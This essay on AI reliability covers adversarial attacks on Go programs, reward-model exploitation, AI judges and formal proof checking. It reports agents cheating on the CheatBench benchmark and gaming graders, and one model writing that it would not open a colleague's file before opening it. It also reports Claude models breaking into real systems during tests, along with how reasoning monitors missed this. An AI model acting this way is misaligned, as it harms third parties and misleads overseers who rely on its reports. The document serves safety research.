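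Wu and Hilton suggest that even "writes buggy code" can be made a precise event by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains a bug and counting the yes answers. The estimate would then measure how often GPT-4 reports a bug, and would leave out any bug that GPT-4 misses.

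## Arguments about trust in superhuman agents

KataGo plays Go better than any person but loses to an opponent that beginners can beat. Tseng and colleagues argue that because great strength did not make an agent reliable in a game with exact rules and a clear goal, nobody should assume that it will in less clearly defined tasks. They expect reliability to be even harder to achieve in those tasks.

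The Go results show that an agent can be superhuman on average and still be unreliable in the worst case. Their implications for other systems are less certain. Nearly all the Go programs that lost to these attacks had learned in the same way as AlphaZero, so the weakness may come from self-play and not from neural networks in general. Go is also difficult for the agent in some respects, because KataGo has to answer every move and can't ask a person for advice or refuse to continue.

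Image classifiers provide some evidence that the problem is wider. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and others at the research group FAR.AI, reports that the best ordinary classifier of the time was right on 91.0% of pictures, while the best one with a guarantee against tiny changes had a guaranteed accuracy of 77.8%. Against changes three times as large, which people still can't see, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 54.6%, less than the 62% that an ordinary classifier from 2012 had managed on unaltered pictures. Accuracy under attack may be higher than the guaranteed figure, but a decade of progress on ordinary pictures had clearly not brought equal progress on altered ones.

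The essay considers the problem solved once nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gives a 20% chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it is never solved.

### Replies to the argument from Go

The attackers played a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. A company that runs an agent on its own computers can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and update the agent while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying such adaptive defences. These defences would make attacks harder, but an attacker can also practise on one system and then attack another. The ring attack won a few percent of its games against programs it had never trained on, and people have learned to carry it out by hand. When many people use identical copies of an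 agent, an attack that works on one copy also works on the others.

Another reply is that people have blind spots too. The FAR.AI essay suggests that people's adversarial examples may just be harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and brains are harder to inspect than networks. But KataGo fails even by a standard that allows for human error, since an amateur would avoid its mistakes. People also differ from one another and usually learn from a loss, whereas a fixed network repeats the mistake whenever someone repeats the attack. If one program replaced several people who check each other's work, the average decision could therefore improve even as a disaster became more likely.

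The reply that an agent can avoid such mistakes by thinking for longer has better support. More search weakened every attack on KataGo, although some still won often against very large amounts of search. In Go, a search eventually reaches the capture, but until then it relies on the same network that made the mistake. An agent that plans a business or a research project may never reach a point where the error becomes obvious.

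### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Rare errors matter less if each does little damage and developers can correct it soon afterwards. A lost game of Go costs nobody much, and KataGo's developers needed only a few months to make a known attack nearly useless. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, calls such situations low-stakes and defines them by three quantities:

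- T is the number of decisions that the system makes.
- ρ is the most that any one decision can change the value of the final outcome.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions.

The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers intend, to the order of

ρ·k·√T.

The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. If ρ = 1 and k = 100, and we ignore the constant factor, the total after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is a million, or 0.01 per decision. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for learning problems with a simple, bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks don't have a loss of this shape, and Christiano argues only that a similar result is plausible for them.

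In this setting, nobody has to predict which states will cause trouble, because the system trains on the states it encounters. But the developers do have to know how good each decision was, and in an unverifiable state they don't, so they lack the feedback they need to retrain the system. Christiano accepts that low-stakes decisions can therefore lead to disaster, because the situation may deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

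If ρ is very large, the bound is useless, because a single decision could do irreparable damage or even prevent the developers from retraining the system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studies such cases using a harmless task, which Daniel Ziegler describes in the AXRP episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, and any new injury in its sentence counted as a catastrophe. The researchers wanted to train the model never to add an injury, whatever it read. According to the FAR.AI essay, the model was still exploitable after a lot of adversarial training.

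A clean test record is also weak evidence when one failure is too many. Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), considers a system that has behaved acceptably in m independent trials. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

n/(m + n + 1).

After a million trials without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 uses and 50% in the next million. Even these estimates assume that the agent faces the same kinds of situations in use as in the trials.

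### Training on descriptions of bad situations

Adversarial training needs concrete inputs on which the system fails, and sometimes nobody can produce one. Hubinger's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knew when he wrote. Suppose a system behaves well until it reads those two primes. Testers can't trigger the failure, because they would have to factor the number first. But if someone publishes the factors, the system can recognise them by multiplying them together.

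Christiano proposed asking the adversary for a description of a bad situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of the input itself. Hubinger develops this into a training method, known as relaxed adversarial training:

1. An adversary proposes a description α.
2. An overseer, which could be a team of people assisted by AI, estimates how likely such a situation is in real use and how likely the system is to behave unacceptably in it. The overseer has to work this out by examining the system's internal workings, since there is no example to run.
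3. Training reduces the product of these two probabilities for the worst description found:

max over α of P(α) · P(unacceptable behaviour | α).

If there is a 1% chance that the factors turn up in use, and a 90% chance that the system then behaves unacceptably, we can calculate that the probability of both is 0.009 without finding the factors.

Christiano sets two conditions for the descriptions. A good system must be able to behave acceptably under all of them, and the adversary must be able to find one that exposes a bad system. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes the system want to kill everyone". In Go, it would rule out "a position that KataGo misplays", because only a perfect player could pass that test.

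Tseng and colleagues mention relaxed adversarial training, which uses descriptions of inputs instead of concrete examples, as a possible way of finding attacks more efficiently. One such description could be "a position in which KataGo has a large closed ring of stones". It would cover all the variants of the ring attack at once, whereas KataGo had to learn each of them separately over nine rounds of training. However, somebody first has to think of rings, and no one seems to have done so before an adversary exploited them. The overseer would also need to predict how KataGo handles rings in general without playing out any examples. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the risk of rare failures without concrete inputs. So far, the methods that Wu and Hilton tested do this only roughly, for single words from small language models.

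The method also aims to prevent only some errors. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, which by that standard include KataGo's loss of its ring. Christiano similarly distinguishes benign failures, in which a system performs badly in a new situation it hasn't learned to handle, from malign failures, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thinks malign failures are less likely and perhaps easier to prevent. A system can be competent only at things it has practised, so the mechanism behind such a failure must have been active during training, when researchers can look for it.

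The errors found in Go are benign, so they provide little direct evidence of how common malign failures are. But a benign error can lead to a malign failure if an AI system that judges another system mistakenly rewards it for pursuing the wrong goal.

### What happens when AI judges AI

Developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an agent's output. They then train the agent to get high ratings from the reward model, which is much faster than asking people each time. For tasks that are too hard for people to judge, researchers have proposed using AI to help the judge, for instance by having two systems debate the answer.

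Gleave's essay argues that such a judge is in the same position as KataGo, with the agent in training as the adversary. The agent can submit as many outputs as the training allows, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the judge is wrong. The objection that attackers need too many queries doesn't apply here, because the agent makes those queries as a normal part of training.

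A calculation with invented numbers shows how a judge's rare error can determine which answer is chosen. Suppose the quality of an agent's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The judge rates every answer correctly except for 1 in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score. A program generates n answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

| Answers to choose from | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
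|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.99996 | 0.37 |

Letting the program choose from more answers helps at first, because it finds better ones. Beyond a certain point, it mostly finds answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. The drop in answer quality does not show up in the judge's scores, and the judge's error rate of 1 in 10,000 would look excellent in an ordinary test.

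Researchers have observed the same pattern in real reward models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which optimising too hard for one reward model's score could lower the score from a stronger reference model. The stronger model served as a substitute for the truth, as KataGo with 800 visits did in the search for errors on Go boards.

Tree search can exploit a value function in a similar way, because it favours the moves with the highest estimates and some of those estimates are too high. This led Leela Chess Zero to replace a winning pawn move with a king move that only draws.

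The danger depends on how developers use the judge's verdict. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk as high when the verdict is the training signal, as with reward models and debate, and as low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished system, because nothing directly trains the system to fool them. But if developers keep changing the training until the system passes the inspection, they may end up selecting a system that fools the tool. The essay recommends methods that still work when some of the judges fail.

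One objection is that a faulty reward model mainly wastes data. When the agent starts exploiting an error, people notice the bad outputs, rate them and retrain the reward model. In the worst case, the agent keeps moving from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful, which is wasteful but probably not dangerous. Gleave has largely accepted this for ordinary training with human feedback. But the correction fails when the outputs are too complicated for people to judge, which is when AI judges would be most useful. Adding more judges only partly helps, since different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

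### How often current agents exploit their graders

Developers have recently found many cases of agents exploiting the systems that grade them. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, undid part of a training run in 2026 after agents learned to write messages to reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to add excessive disclaimers because these earned a reward meant for honesty. The UK AI Security Institute found agents probing its test software for leaked solutions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising results from machine learning, many of them exploits of this kind. In one, an agent in a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

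CheatBench, a September 2026 benchmark by Phan and colleagues, measures how often agents cheat when they have the chance. Each task is difficult, and its setting, such as a job interview, makes clear that the agent should do its own work. Each task also contains a clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the picture's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it opens the file, but not if it only notices the clue. An earlier benchmark used impossible tasks, where an agent that changed a broken test might only have been trying to repair it. Phan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making every task look possible.

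The table shows the results for nine agents. In the mathematics tasks, cheating usually meant opening a planted proof. In the games, the agent played chess or Go from a favourable position and cheated if it consulted a strong program.

| Agent | Overall | Mathematics | Games | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 2% | 10% |
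| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 93% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

The overall figure averages ten categories. One of them measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, so the average is not strictly a share of tasks.

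An agent's behaviour in one category is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the games but opened the planted proof, or did something similar, in 62% of the mathematics tasks. The software that connects a model to its tools also has a large effect. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own software with a general-purpose version, Muse Spark's average over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Telling agents not to cheat often helped but didn't reliably stop them.

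In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein. After a checking tool rejected seven of its designs, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, but it opened the colleague's file in its next action. A monitor that relied on what the model wrote would have been misled.

Phan and colleagues conclude from a comparison on four tasks that earlier models cheat less, but the detailed results are more mixed. GPT-5, an earlier model, cheated in 95% of the creative writing tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 35%. The benchmark also covers only the opportunities to cheat that its designers planned, and Phan and colleagues warn that a low score is no evidence that an agent doesn't cheat. The benchmark's labels partly depend on a language model that reads the record of each task.

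### Outputs that can be checked without trusting the agent

For some outputs, people don't need to trust the agent at all, because they can check the output themselves. A valid proof shows that a theorem is true even if the agent cheated in an interview by copying the proof from a planted file. Someone who can't factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number.

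Computer-checked proofs extend this to much of mathematics. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel rejects a wrong step however convincing the argument is, even if no person would have noticed the mistake.

The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists every finite simple group, and these are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a complete Lean version of about 43.1 million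 lines in 24 days.

Nobody could read all of that, but the kernel checked every logical step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also uncovered a fault in a published argument for one of the theorems, and their version proves the theorem by another route. The agents didn't have to be reliable for this to work. If 99 of every 100 attempts at a step had failed, the kernel would have rejected the failures, and the finished proof would be just as sound.

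The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups years before there was a formal proof. It takes only a few lines to state that every finite simple group belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions, but those lines depend on definitions of all the families and exceptions.

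A small error in a definition can make a theorem worthless. A simple group has exactly two normal subgroups (a special kind of group inside it), the trivial one and the whole group. If someone defined a simple group as one with no normal subgroups at all, no group would qualify, since every group has at least the trivial one. The classification would then be true only because there would be no simple groups, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines.

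People also need to check the permitted axioms. Van Doorn wanted to write down statements without proving them, so he added an axiom that lets Lean accept any statement without proof. This was reasonable for his purpose, but an agent could use the same axiom to "prove" anything. An agent trained to get its proofs accepted is optimising against the checker, so it could learn to exploit a loose axiom or a bug. The checker's advantage over a reward model is that people can read the list of axioms and inspect the kernel.

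Comparing the formal text with its source still takes human judgement. A team at Tsinghua University used AI to formalise four theorems from the same classification in about 994,000 lines. China Science Daily (2026) reports that one of the main difficulties was telling whether the formal text was faithful to the original. The team's system stops and consults a person when something is doubtful. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes links from each formal statement to the matching passage in an algebraic geometry textbook of about 7,500 pages. These links make it easier to compare the two versions, although somebody still has to do it.

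Other decisions have no usable checker, either because checking them would take too much computation or because the goal has no exact definition. Whether a Go move wins is an exact question, but in most positions a proof would have to cover far more replies than any computer can examine. The second problem arises when an agent is asked for a good research plan, since "good" has no exact meaning here. Developers could have a computer check something more precise, such as whether the plan stays within its budget, but then an agent could pass the check with a bad plan.

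### When a simulated target was real

Whether an agent was allowed to do something is also hard to define formally, because the same action can be harmless in one situation and a crime in another. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

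In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

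Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It later tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the record and changing the evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw single pieces of the evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was also willing to risk harm to complete its task.

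The incidents resemble an attack on an agent's observations. The instructions acted as a false reading because they described a sealed simulation when the computer was in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic had also not tested this situation, since none of its earlier security exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution.

In other ways, these incidents are unlike adversarial examples. Nobody designed the situation to make the models fail, and there were many noticeable signs that the systems were real. The right action changed while the model carried on as it would have in a simulation, whereas in a classic adversarial example the system's answer changes and the right answer stays the same. People can also easily tell that the action was wrong without any skill at hacking, while judging a move by KataGo can take more skill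 at Go than anyone has. In the worst incident, the agent didn't stop when the evidence became clearer, as it should have if it had merely misread its situation, so better perception alone would probably not have prevented that incident.

Such failures can look extremely rare until the right situation comes up. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other incident as serious as these four. But in most of those records, the models probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

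The search also depended on AI judges. An AI agent ran the first search and overlooked a set of records that contained the fourth incident. In the larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records picked out by a simple scan. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic already knew what to look for when it tested them.

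In the simulated versions, an action that would hurt real people harms nobody, however convincing the simulation is. This weakness is hard to avoid because testers can't safely give a model real victims. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Testers can describe the situation that worries them but can't present it to the system, as with the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has been able to compute.
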